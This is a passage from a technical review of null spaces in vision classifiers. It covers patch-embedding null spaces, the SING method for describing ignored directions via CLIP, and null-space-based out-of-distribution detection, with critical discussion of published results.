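In seven of the eight models, the null space is exactly as large as the shape of the matrix requires. The exception is ViT-base with 16-pixel patches, whose matrix is square and so need not have a null space. Its two null dimensions could come from training, or from rounding very small singular values to zero. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports singular values from 0.00004 to 9.57 for a model of the same type. Half of them were below 0.05, so the matrix shrinks many input directions almost to zero,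 though few, if any, are exactly null.

Wang and colleagues wanted to publish images that only one chosen model could use, so they added strong random noise along that model's low-gain directions. When they chose ViT-base, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 81.6 to 81.3 per cent, while four models with other architectures scored 0.0 per cent on the same images. Models with the same architecture as the chosen model but different weights scored at most 1.2 per cent across the five architectures tested.

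These results suggest that much of a first layer's effective null space is specific to one set of weights. If a model's low-gain directions contained only what is irrelevant to recognising objects, other good classifiers should be nearly insensitive to them too. The chosen model's own insensitivity is also fragile. Compressing the altered images as JPEGs, which changes pixel values slightly, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 98.7 to 68.4 per cent.

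The evidence is less direct for ResNet-50, whose first layer is a convolution. It turns each window of 147 numbers into 64, so every window has at least 83 null dimensions. But the windows overlap, and noise that is null in one window may not be null in the next. The guarantee that Wang and colleagues derive for this model holds exactly only when the layer processes each window separately, which is how they evaluated it.

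In some patch embeddings, the effective null space does reflect the task. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, studied networks that generate images by gradually removing noise. They ordered the 768 directions of a patch by how much clean images vary along them, and found that the first eight accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. They then trained the same architecture either to predict the clean image or to predict its difference from the noise, called the velocity. They measured the embedding's gain along each direction, meaning the squared length of its output for a unit input:

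| Training target | Share of gain on the 64 most variable directions | Share on the 64 least variable |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 61.5% | 0.04% |
| Velocity | 10.0% | 7.0% |

An even spread would put 8.3 per cent on each group. The matrix had the same shape in both cases, so the difference must come from training. A network that predicts the velocity has to pass on the noise in every direction, but the clean image hardly varies in most directions.

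Directions that are nearly null for the first embedding still affect the generated image. At each step, a formula outside the network combines the network's prediction of the clean image with the original noisy input, including the parts that the embedding suppressed.

### Whether the row-space image shows what a network sees

Li and Short display digits with their null components removed, which makes them much harder to make out, and present these pictures as what the network "sees". The comparison correctly shows that the network does not need the visible shape in the form people recognise, but it is misleading as a picture of what the network perceives.

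The original digit and its row-space part produce the same first-layer output, as does every image that differs from them by a null vector, so the network responds identically to all of them. The row-space part is special only in having the smallest squared length, so displaying it rather than another of these images is a mathematical convention.

The network can have information about a shape even when no shape is visible. The first layer's 32 numbers were enough to classify 99.79 per cent of the training digits. In natural images, neighbouring pixels are correlated, so the part that a layer keeps can predict much of what it discards. Some image generators rely on this. Luo, Huang and Yao (2026), in *What kills v-prediction?*, analyse a type of generator whose embedding compresses each patch from 768 numbers to 128, which leaves at least 640 null dimensions. They show mathematically that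 such a generator can fill in each discarded component with its average value given the components it kept. Li and Short's combined images break the correlation between the kept and discarded parts by taking them from different pictures.

Parts of the row-space image also have no effect on the answer, because later layers discard more, though usually not along the same directions for every image. Liu and colleagues looked for similar losses in the layers after the patch embedding of two vision transformers. They used gradient descent to find large noise that barely changed the logits across about 9,500 photographs. This noise also did little harm on new photographs, but shuffling its entries made it much more damaging. The later layers are therefore insensitive to large changes in particular directions that the patch embedding preserves.

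Some of the visible noise may be unrelated to what the network learned. Li and Short repeated the comparison with a second network of the same size and got different pictures from the same digits. One likely reason is that weights start at random values. Under plain gradient descent, each training step changes a row of W₁ only by a combination of training images. Any part of the starting weights at right angles to all those images stays unchanged and can appear as noise in the row-space picture.

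A single image cannot show a network's nonlinear invariances, so *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) argues that understanding a unit requires the whole set of images that activate it strongly. Early units in VGG-19 often responded to a pattern regardless of its phase (the exact position of its light and dark bands), but early units in ResNet-50 did this much less often.

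*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested whether people could recognise images that a ResNet50 treated as equivalent. It made these images by stretching an image's representation at a chosen stage, from the pixels to a late layer. For an ordinary ResNet50, people recognised images from a late layer better than those from the pixels or a middle layer. For a version trained to resist adversarial changes, the images were easier to recognise overall, and those made by stretching the pixels were easiest. The apparent gap between human and machine vision therefore depends on which stage is stretched and how the network was trained.

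## Describing a classifier's ignored directions in words and pictures

Unlike a null direction of the first layer, a null direction of the classifier head cannot be viewed directly as an image. ResNet50's head ignores at least 1,048 dimensions, and the weights alone do not show whether these encode backgrounds, colours or parts of the object.

Yadid and colleagues developed SING (Semantic Interpretation of the Null-space Geometry) to describe in words the directions a classifier ignores. They released it in March 2026, and a later version appeared that June in the proceedings of CVPR, a major computer vision conference. The method alters a feature in a way that the classifier's head ignores, translates the original and altered features into a shared image-text space, and measures the distance between them.

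### Earlier readings of singular vectors

Most earlier work that applied the SVD to trained weights looked at the directions with the highest gain. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) start from the belief that these directions drive a network's success.

A convolution can be written as a matrix that acts on the whole image or as one that acts on a single patch, so they first had to choose between the two. For the second layer of VGG-16, the whole-image matrix has about 3.2 million singular values and the patch matrix has 64. They chose the patch matrix, partly because a measure computed from its singular values predicted the test accuracy of several families of networks much better.

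For each image, they measured how well its patches align with each input direction and multiplied the result by that direction's gain to get a signal. They called a direction significant for a class if its signal passed a threshold in most of the class's images, usually 75 per cent of them. A direction significant for several classes should correspond to a general feature, and one significant for a single class to a more specific feature. To identify these features, they looked at typical images from those classes and generated images that produced a strong signal.

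A null direction has a gain of zero, so its signal is always zero and it never counts as significant. Praggastis and colleagues also avoided starting from a list of human concepts, because a network may use features that nobody has named. Yadid and colleagues instead study null directions and describe them with a vocabulary that a person supplies.

### Translating features into CLIP

The vocabulary comes from CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network. Its developers trained the two together on captioned images so that an image and its caption get vectors that point in similar directions. One can check whether a photograph shows a jellyfish by computing the angle between its vector and the vector for "a photo of a jellyfish", where a smaller angle means a better match.

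ResNet50's features lie in a different space from CLIP's, so they have to be mapped into it. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear map works surprisingly well. They passed ImageNet's training images through both a classifier and CLIP, which gave each image a feature f and a CLIP vector e. They chose a matrix A and an offset b to minimise the average of ‖Af + b − e‖². Across many pairs of models, maps of this kind explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the target vectors.

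They tested the translated features by using CLIP's text vectors to classify images. Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85 per cent accuracy on a task with 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores. Most models recognised colours better than CLIP. The models did only slightly better than chance on digits and other characters, probably because classifying ImageNet images rarely requires telling digits apart. Such a translator cannot identify concepts of that kind, whichever part of the feature it is applied to.

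Moayeri and colleagues also translated the weight vector for each class in three classifier heads into a single word. Human annotators judged between 92 and 95 per cent of these words relevant to the class. This is good evidence that translation works for directions the head uses, but the annotators judged no null directions, because the class vectors are the rows of the head's matrix and so span its row space. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) also uses a linear map into CLIP to describe the features that drive a prediction. Such features are easier to check than null directions because changing them should change the output.

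Yadid and colleagues fitted their linear translator with ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. They compared it with three nonlinear translators on 2,000 images from 16 classes:

| Translator | Mean cosine similarity to CLIP's own vector | Equivalent angle | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.895 | 26.5° | 0.091 |
| Three-layer network | 0.905 | 25.2° | 0.082 |
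| Residual network | 0.905 | 25.2° | 0.082 |
| Four-layer network | 0.902 | 25.5° | 0.084 |

They kept the linear translator for its stability. The best nonlinear one had about 10 per cent less squared error, so the loss in accuracy is small.

A cosine similarity of 0.895 is harder to judge. CLIP's image vectors lie in one fairly narrow cone and its text vectors in another, a separation that *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls the modality gap. A translator that always returned the average image vector would therefore score well above zero, but the comparison of translators does not include that baseline.

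### Two scores and a picture

The simplest use of SING compares a feature f with f̃, the same feature after null removal. If T is the translator, t is the text vector for a concept, and θ is the angle between two vectors, the scores are:

```
Image Score      IS = θ(T(f), T(f̃))
Attribute Score  AS = θ(T(f), t) − θ(T(f̃), t)
```

The Image Score measures the total change, and the Attribute Score measures the change relative to one concept. For example, if a translated feature is 70 degrees from "jellyfish" before null removal and 76 degrees afterwards, the Attribute Score is −6 degrees. This means the null component had been bringing the feature closer to "jellyfish". The sign convention follows the online demo, *SING* (2026). Many of the published results use only the absolute value of the score.

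The Attribute Score cannot be larger than the Image Score. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, so rotating a vector by 10 degrees changes its angle to any fixed text vector by at most 10 degrees.

Yadid and colleagues illustrate the scale with a series of pictures:

| Image Score | Attribute Score |
|---|---|
| 4.0° | 1.58° |
| 10.8° | 3.80° |
| 23.0° | 4.70° |
| 29.0° | 9.48° |
| 36.2° | 11.29° |

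They describe changes below about 10 degrees in the Image Score or 3 degrees in the Attribute Score as barely perceptible. In the demo, an Image Score above 12 degrees or an Attribute Score above 4 degrees counts as substantial. These rules of thumb are based on examples, and other images may need different thresholds.

Yadid and colleagues made the pictures with Karlo, a public version of UnCLIP, which can generate an image from a CLIP image vector. They rescaled each altered vector to the original's length and used the same random noise every time, so any difference between two pictures comes from the difference in direction between their vectors.

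SING can also move a feature towards a chosen concept. Yadid and colleagues compute the gradient of the feature's similarity to a text prompt, project it onto the null space, and take a step:

```
f' = f + a Πₙ g
```

Here g is the gradient and a is the size of the step, which has no effect on the logits.

### What the comparisons found

Yadid and colleagues applied null removal to 10,000 features from each of five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet50, ResNeXt101, BiT-ResNet, EfficientNet and DinoViT. In their view, a good classifier can discard plenty of visual detail but should keep what identifies the object. They therefore compared the models by the ratio between the two scores, using the class name as the concept. DinoViT did best, and they single out ResNet50 for leaking class meaning into its null space.

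They found the same contrast within classes. DinoViT's Attribute Scores were low for every class they compared, but ResNet50's were higher and varied much more between classes, with especially high scores for porcupines and sports cars. The size of the head cannot explain this variation, because every class shares the same head.

The two models' rankings of the classes did not correlate significantly. Yadid and colleagues conclude that the leaks depend on the model and not on the classes themselves. But if DinoViT's scores are all close to zero, their ranking may be mostly noise, and noise would not match ResNet50's ranking whatever causes the leaks.

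They also tested 30 concepts on two of DinoViT's classes, with about 1,300 images per class. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so most of the images must have come from the training set. For Arabian camels, null removal barely changed the angle to any of the concepts they highlight, and the closest of the 30 was "desert". The changes were much larger for jellyfish.

Yadid and colleagues suggest that a low Attribute Score for a loosely related concept can reveal a spurious correlation. If "desert" survives null removal, the head still has access to it and may be using it to recognise camels, but it may also have that access without relying on it. A direct test would vary the desert content within the row space and check whether the camel logit changes.

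Starting from ResNet50 features, Yadid and colleagues took small text-guided steps in the null space towards Arabian camels, starfish, pirates, jellyfish and jeeps. The pictures shifted clearly towards each target even though the logits stayed the same.

They regard this as a security risk because someone could change a feature's meaning without affecting the classifier's decision. An attacker would need to alter the features inside the running system. The classifier would still give the answer it gave for the original image, so the attack would harm anything else that uses the features, such as an image search tool.

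### How much the shape of the head explains

The difference between DinoViT and ResNet50 may come partly from the shapes of their heads, which guarantee at least 24 null dimensions in DinoViT and 1,048 in ResNet50. DinoViT's minimum assumes 1,024 features, which is probably right, but that number is only a default in the supplement's code and the user can override it. The vision transformers released with the original DINO method in 2021 had 384 or 768 features, and a head with 768 features and 1,000 classes need not have a null space. The real numbers may also be higher than the minimums, because Yadid and colleagues say they use an approximate null space, which could include directions with a small gain.

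Their test with a fixed angle was meant to make the comparison fair. They moved sports car features towards the prompt "an image of a jellyfish", choosing the size of the step so that the Image Score was 40 degrees in every model. The table adds the usual feature widths of these architectures to their results:

| Model | Features | Null dimensions that the shape forces | Share of feature space | Size of Attribute Score towards "jellyfish" |
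|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 1,280 | 280 | 22% | 12.4° ± 0.5° |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 1,048 | 51% | 12.0° ± 0.3° |
| ResNeXt101 | 2,048 | 1,048 | 51% | 11.2° ± 0.5° |
| BiT-ResNet | 2,048 | 1,048 | 51% | 9.2° ± 0.3° |
| DinoViT | 1,024 | 24 | 2% | 5.0° ± 0.6° |

Fixing the angle and taking the ratio of the two scores both correct for the length of the step. Without either correction, a model could score badly just because its null components are long.

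Neither correction accounts for the number of dimensions in the null space, which limits how closely a step within it can follow the gradient towards "jellyfish". If the null spaces were randomly oriented, the projected gradient would keep about half of its squared length in ResNet50 and about a fiftieth in DinoViT. Most of the 40-degree change in DinoViT would then be unrelated to jellyfish. DinoViT could therefore do best on this test even if training had given its null space no special content.

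A step that fails to steer at all would not score zero either. In CLIP, the angle between an image and a matching text is usually large because of the modality gap. Suppose it starts at 75 degrees and the feature moves 40 degrees in a direction unrelated to the prompt. The cosine of the new angle is cos 40° × cos 75° ≈ 0.198, so the angle grows to 78.6 degrees, which is 3.6 degrees farther from the prompt. Since the published scores are absolute values, this step would score 3.6, which is not far from DinoViT's 5.0.

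Still, the number of null dimensions does not fully explain the scores. EfficientNet scores slightly higher than ResNet50 with about a quarter as many forced null dimensions. BiT-ResNet scores almost 3 degrees lower than ResNet50, although their heads have the same shape. That gap is several times the standard deviations, so differences in training or in the rest of the architecture evidently matter too.

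To cover more architectures, Yadid and colleagues later extended the ratio comparison to 13 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6 per cent for VGG-16 to 89.9 per cent for EVA-02-L. They do not relate the results to the width of the head, but the wider set would be well suited to doing so. DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Base, DeiT-3-L and EVA-02-L normally have 1,024 features, so their heads would have the same shape as DinoViT's. If these models all had similar ratios despite their different training, the shape of the head would be the likely cause.

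Another test would use only ResNet50 and restrict the text-guided steps to 24 randomly chosen dimensions of its null space. If ResNet50's Attribute Score then fell to about 5 degrees, the advantage that Yadid and colleagues attribute to DinoViT's training would need another explanation.

### What the translator contributes

Both scores depend on how the translator maps null directions. For a linear translator with matrix A, removing the null component of a feature f changes its translation by exactly AΠₙf. Fitting may not determine this change uniquely, because the null component can duplicate information in the row space.

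Suppose that a feature has two coordinates, r and n, and the head reads only r. In every training image both coordinates equal s, the amount of some visual property that CLIP also records. A translator that predicts s from r and n could use any of these weights:

| Weight on r | Weight on n | Prediction for a real image | Prediction after null removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | s | s |
| ½ | ½ | s | s/2 |
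| 0 | 1 | s | 0 |

All three translators fit the data perfectly, but null removal has a completely different effect under each. Ridge regression selects the middle one because it has the smallest sum of squared weights. Under SING, half the property would then appear to have leaked into the null space, although the head has full access to it through r.

Real features are unlikely to contain such perfect copies, but partial duplication is plausible. Jacobsen and colleagues found a nearly complete second copy of the digit labels among the numbers that their classifier ignored. We therefore cannot tell from an Attribute Score whether a classifier lacks some information or has a spare copy that it does not use.

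A better test would fit one translator to whole features and another to their row-space parts alone, then compare how well they predict CLIP's vectors for new images. If they did equally well, the null component would add nothing that CLIP's vectors encode and a linear map can recover. If the first did clearly better, the difference would measure how much the null component adds to the prediction.

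Yadid and colleagues ran a different check on the translator. They trained new classifier heads on 500,000 row-space features, before and after translation into CLIP, and compared the two accuracies across models. The correlation was 0.972, so models whose row-space features do well before translation also tend to do well after it. But this result provides little evidence about the null components, since the features had none.

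They also repeated the comparison of five models with EVA02, another model that embeds images and text together, in place of CLIP. This tests whether the ranking depends on peculiarities of CLIP's space. The check is not fully independent, because EVA02's developers trained it partly to reproduce the features of a CLIP model. The problem of duplicated information also remains, since it affects a linear translator into any space.

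Another problem with null removal is that it sets the null component to zero, although the component's average over real images may be far from zero. ResNet50's features can't be negative, so their average is a long vector, and some of it probably lies in the null space. Removing the null component then subtracts both a part that is the same for every image and a part that varies. The constant part doesn't help distinguish a porcupine from a sports car, but it still contributes to the Image Score. Replacing each null component with the average one would remove only the varying part, which carries information about the image.

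The translator's errors are large compared with the changes that SING measures. At a cosine similarity of 0.895, a translated feature is typically about 26 degrees from the vector that CLIP gives the same image, while the demo's threshold for a substantial Image Score is 12 degrees. A translated feature is therefore only a rough guide to where CLIP would place the image. The scores are still not meaningless, because errors that affect both features equally cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

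The translator is also applied to partial features after null removal, although it was fitted to whole ones. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) instead splits an image's representation into contributions from different parts of the network and fits a separate linear map for each, so that the translated contributions add up to the CLIP vector. This approach would not resolve the ambiguity for SING, because separate maps for the row-space and null parts, fitted jointly, could still divide duplicated information between them in any proportion.

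### Whether any image has the altered feature

The guarantee of equal logits applies to features and does not ensure that some image would produce the altered feature. For ResNet50, there is good reason to doubt that such an image exists, because its feature values are averages of ReLU outputs and cannot be negative, while null removal can easily produce negative values.

For example, in the three-feature head from the first section, the feature vector (3, 0, 0) has logits (3, 0). Removing its null component, (1, 1, −1), leaves (2, −1, 1), which has the same logits. If these features came from ReLU units, no image could produce the −1. ResNet50 has 2,048 features, many of them close to zero for any given image. Removing the null component changes nearly all of them, so at least one will almost certainly become negative.

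DinoViT's features are constrained differently because the supplement's code takes them directly from a LayerNorm, which gives every vector the same mean and standard deviation before applying a learned scale and offset to each entry. The possible features therefore lie on a curved surface, and subtracting a null component will usually move a feature off it. The displacement may be small because there are only 24 null dimensions.

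An unreachable feature can still be useful for studying the head because it shows which differences the head would ignore if it received them. It does not show that two real images with those differences would get the same logits, which is what most users of a classifier would want to know.

The rendered pictures are even further removed from the classifier. UnCLIP generates a plausible image from a translated vector, without any information about the classifier's logits. Even when the feature is unaltered, it produces a new picture rather than the original photograph. Yadid and colleagues use the pictures only as illustrations and report no checks that pass them back through the classifier. Their abstract describes SING as constructing "equivalent images", but they establish equivalence only for the features.

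Suppose a text-guided step towards "jellyfish" alters a sports car feature so that it yields a convincing picture of a jellyfish. The altered feature has exactly the same logits as the original, but ResNet50 would probably classify the picture as a jellyfish, since it recognises jellyfish well enough in photographs. The picture would then not be an example of something that ResNet50 confuses with a sports car.

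Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem because their invertible classifier could turn altered features back into images. Feather and colleagues, who worked with ordinary networks, checked each metamer by passing it through the network.

SING could adopt a similar check by rendering both the original and the altered feature, passing the two pictures through the classifier, and comparing their logits. Rendering the original is important because it shows how much the logits change through translation and rendering alone. A more demanding version would search directly for an image whose feature matches the altered one and report how close the search came.

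One comparison of rendered pictures suggests that null directions hold less class meaning than other directions. Yadid and colleagues applied the null, random and high-gain changes from their check on the logits to a single feature, and rendered each result with four random seeds. The null change preserved the overall identity of the object, while the other two altered the picture more noticeably. One feature is too few to support a general conclusion, but repeating the comparison over thousands of features would give the Attribute Score the baseline it needs.

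## What unfamiliar inputs leave in the null space

Yadid and colleagues describe a null component in words. Other researchers only measure it, to judge whether an input resembles the training data. They reason that a classifier head trained on cats and dogs uses features that separate the two. A photograph of a lorry also produces a feature vector, part of which may lie along directions the head does not use. That part does not affect the logits, so the classifier may confidently label the lorry a dog even though the lorry's null component is quite unlike a dog's.

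### How researchers measure detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data. A detector gives each input a score and rejects it as unfamiliar if the score passes a threshold. The two standard measures of success are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones, so lower is better.

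Many detectors use only the logits. A common one is the energy score, −log Σ exp(lₖ), where lₖ is the logit for class k. Familiar inputs usually have at least one large logit and therefore low energy. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) points out that two features that differ by a null vector have the same energy, however far apart they are.

Their main remedy is an extra linear layer before the head, which passes on fewer features and so leaves the head with a smaller null space. With their changes to training, the FPR95 of an existing detector on a 100-class version of ImageNet fell from 40.0 to about 35.9 per cent. But the extra layer has its own null space. Together, the two layers still turn the original features into one score per class, so they discard at least as many dimensions as the head alone had to. The improvement probably comes from how the change affects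 what the network learns.

### Scoring the null component

The alternative is to measure the part that the logits miss. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called NuSA:

```
NuSA(x) = (length of the row-space part of x) / (length of x)
```

It is the cosine of the angle between x and the row space. The three-feature head from the first section gives the same logits, (2, 1), to all of these features, so their energy is also the same (−2.31):

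| Feature | Null component | NuSA | Angle to the row space |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0° |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, −1) | 0.63 | 51° |
| (3, 2, −1) | (2, 2, −2) | 0.38 | 68° |

A low score is not suspicious in itself. If training images typically score about 0.63, then 1.00 is as unusual as 0.38.

Cook and colleagues added the score for every fully connected layer to the training loss. Minimising this loss lowers the scores of the training images, which pushes their activations into the null spaces. At test time, however, their algorithm rejects inputs with low scores. As printed, the two steps conflict, so one of them probably has the wrong sign.

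"Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks" tested NuSA on CIFAR-10 by treating some of the ten classes as known and the rest as outliers, in all 1,012 combinations with between two and nine known classes. A small network classified features from a larger WideResNet, and adding NuSA's extra loss term hardly changed the small network's accuracy. With five known classes, NuSA detected outliers better than several dedicated methods but worse than three methods based on distances or angles between data points. The WideResNet had already trained on all ten classes, so its features separated even the "unknown" ones. Classes that are new to the whole network could be harder to detect.

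NuSA also works without special training. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the head of BiT, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. NuSA distinguished ImageNet photographs from close-ups of textures with an AUROC of 95.5 per cent, compared with 86.9 per cent for the best score based on logits or probabilities.

### Ignored by the weights or rare in the data

ViM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses a different set of directions. They collect the features of 200,000 training images, shift the origin so that the head's bias disappears, and find the directions that account for most of the features' squared length. For BiT they keep 1,000 of its 2,048 directions. The part of a new feature outside these is its residual r. ViM ranks inputs by

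```
α‖r‖ − log Σ exp(lₖ)
```

where α puts the residual on the same scale as the largest logit. An input looks suspicious if it has a large residual and small logits.

BiT's residual space has 1,048 dimensions, as many as the shape of its head forces into the null space, but nothing requires the two spaces to coincide. The null space depends on the weights, and the residual space on where the training features lie, like the unused directions discussed earlier. In the small example, suppose that the third feature is zero in all the training data:

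| Feature | Length of null component | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1.73 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Only the first feature has a null component. It looks like the training data, and the second feature does not. The residual gives the right answer here, but it would fail for an input that varied in ordinary directions by an unusual amount or in an unusual combination.

On BiT, the choice of test images mattered more than the choice between these two spaces:

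| Score | Based on | AUROC, textures | AUROC, plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Logits | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| KL Matching | Class probabilities | 86.9% | 93.0% |
| NuSA | Null space of the head | 95.5% | Below 76.8% |
| Residual | Rare directions in the data | 97.7% | 76.8% |
| ViM | Residual and logits | 98.9% | 89.3% |

The plants and animals come from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Their residuals averaged 4.65 in length, compared with 8.16 for the textures. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shorter residuals are why ViM gains less on iNaturalist. A new species of plant consists largely of features that the classifier has already learned to use, so the unfamiliar part is how those features combine.

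A detector of this kind does not need a large null space. Wang and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16, whose head maps 768 features to 1,000 classes and so need not have a null space. The residual alone still averaged an AUROC of 92.9 per cent across four sets of unfamiliar images. But the energy score, which uses only the logits, reached 94.9 per cent. ViM, which combines the logits with the residual, reached 96.2 per cent, so adding the residual helped only slightly.

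### Large and small shifts

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of the two kinds of space. It uses the SVD to divide a head's input directions into a decisive group, which has high gains, and an insignificant group, which contains the null space and the directions with the lowest gains. It places the boundary so that the two parts of a training feature have about the same length on average.

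To score an image, the method takes the insignificant part of its feature and finds the training images whose insignificant parts point in the most similar directions. The score is based on the average cosine similarity to these images. Unlike NuSA's score, it depends on the direction of the insignificant part and not on its length.

They then applied the same score to other parts of ResNet-50's features. "Near" images show classes that are missing from ImageNet but resemble its content. "Far" images include textures and wildlife:

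| Part of the feature | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| Whole feature | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Insignificant | 67.5% | 92.7% |
| Exact null space | 66.4% | 92.2% |
| Rare directions in the data | 64.1% | 71.6% |
| Rare directions, plus the direction that softmax ignores | 65.7% | 90.6% |

For far images, the ignored part works much better than the whole feature, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the exact null space. For near images, the ignored part works worse than the whole feature. These results fit the explanation for the wildlife photographs, since an image that resembles the known classes differs from them mainly along directions that the head uses.

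Rare directions do badly in this table partly because the score uses only cosines. ViM, which measures the length of the residual and adds the energy, had an AUROC of 92.7 per cent on the same far images.

The direction added in the last row raises every logit equally. In ResNet-50, it almost exactly matches the direction with the smallest nonzero gain. Zöngür and colleagues believe that training produces this match, and the mathematics of cross-entropy supports this. The predicted probabilities and the correct label both sum to one, so each training step changes the rows of W by amounts that sum to zero. The sum of the rows therefore keeps its random starting value, or shrinks if training penalises large weights, while other combinations of rows can grow. Yet the training features vary a lot along this direction, which overlaps most with the direction of highest variance.

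Zöngür and colleagues think that null directions help with detection because training doesn't affect them, so the network behaves along them like one with random weights, whose features can support many tasks. This explanation is only partly convincing. The gradient of the loss with respect to a feature lies entirely in the row space, so the loss gives no direct signal to change the null component. But the earlier layers compute both components with the same weights, so any update to those weights can change both. Comparing the null component with features from an untrained network would show how random it is.

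The benefit also varies between networks. On MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, the insignificant part reached 96.4 per cent on textures but only 70.4 on wildlife, and averaged over four datasets it did worse than the simplest baseline, the highest class probability. *GradPCA* (2025) finds more generally that the quality of a network's features, and pretraining in particular, helps determine which detectors succeed. Zöngür and colleagues get their best results by combining the insignificant part with an energy score computed from the decisive part. On ResNet-50, the combination reached 84.2 per cent on near images and 97.0 on far ones.

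### When the signal disappears

All these methods need familiar and unfamiliar inputs to differ outside the directions that separate the classes. Long training can lead to neural collapse, in which features of images from the same class converge on a single point and the class averages spread out until they are equally far apart. With C classes, the averages span only C − 1 dimensions around their common centre, and the rows of the head line up with them. Familiar images then hardly vary in any other direction.

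Neural collapse could make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, because even a slight deviation outside the main directions would be unusual. But such a deviation may barely change the total distance. Suppose a familiar image is typically 3 units from its nearest training image along the main directions and 0.1 along the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the latter. An unfamiliar image at distances of 3 and 0.3 has a total distance of 3.015 instead of 3.002, a difference too small to notice. The distance along the remaining directions is ten standard deviations above its typical value when measured separately.

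Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, therefore measure nearest-neighbour distances separately in the two spaces, standardise each, and add them. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs, this gave an FPR95 of 2.3 per cent, compared with 31.3 for ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. The digits are weak evidence for residuals, though, because the energy score missed only 0.01 per cent of them. The average over seven datasets is more persuasive, at 26.7 per cent compared with 36.8 for ordinary distance and 50.6 for energy. ViM did very badly on this network, averaging 86.2 per cent, but reached 18.4 on the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10.

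Peng and colleagues also prove that their error rate approaches zero as neural collapse becomes complete. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs keep a fixed distance from familiar ones while the variation among familiar ones vanishes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this assumption can fail.

Some classifiers are trained only on images from one domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Every class shares the look of the domain, so features that distinguish a tissue slide from a street scene do not help predict the label. The training loss therefore does not favor keeping these features, and the network may suppress the corresponding directions for every input, including street scenes. If both kinds of input have almost no component outside the class directions, they are hard to distinguish using distances or logits.

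Yang and colleagues measure this with the effective rank, which is 5 if a network's features vary equally along five directions and not at all along others. On six of eight datasets, the effective rank of ResNet-50's 2,048 features was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were the rocks and rubbish datasets, whose images vary greatly within each class. For the standard single-domain models, FPR95 could exceed 50 per cent even when the unfamiliar images came from a completely different domain.

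On the six collapsed datasets, on average, unfamiliar images still had more energy outside the class directions than familiar ones in 28 of 30 comparisons. A difference in averages may not be enough for a detector, which has to judge images one at a time.

Yang and colleagues restored some of the lost variation using DINOv2, a network that learned from varied images without labels. They removed the directions that separate the classes from DINOv2's features, then trained the classifier to reproduce what remained. FPR95 for images from other domains fell by 11 to 13 percentage points for three detectors, including ViM. DINOv2's own features missed 1.1 per cent of such images but 81.2 per cent of images of new classes within the domain. Detecting a change of domain and detecting a new class seem to need different features.

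### From single inputs to whole models

Researchers have also used null components to explain why classifiers fail on new kinds of data. In *Don't forget the nullspace!* (2023), Idnani, Madan and colleagues argue that images from a new domain can fall into the null space of the features learned from the original one. They report this failure in networks trained on five datasets, including rotated digits and wildlife photographs from camera traps. This failure may be related to a pattern described in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), where predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar.

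Idnani and colleagues improved accuracy on new domains by projecting intermediate-layer activations onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy. At least some of the discarded directions must have affected the output, because removing only exact null directions would have left it unchanged. The original data probably produced little activation along those directions.

In *Quantifying Overfitting*, Rezaei and Sabokrou (2023) try to detect overfitting in a downloaded model without its training data. They run a few test images through the model and average two angles over those images. The angle α is between an image's feature and the weight vector of its true class, and β is between the feature and the null space of the other classes' weights. They count β as negative, so their overfitting score, α + β, is high when the feature is far from its own class's vector and close to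 that null space. They reason that a healthy model retains some relation between similar classes, which keeps a cat's feature out of the null space of the "dog" weights.

Across eleven ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10, the score correlates at 0.59 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Nearly all of that correlation comes from one model with a gap of 16 percentage points, and without it the correlation is 0.03. The score ranks models correctly when their training accuracies are nearly equal, but someone who has downloaded a model of unknown origin cannot check that condition. On CIFAR-100, a model with a gap of 11 points scored slightly worse than one with a gap of 34. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the scores ranged from 39 to 72 although no gap exceeded 2.5 points.

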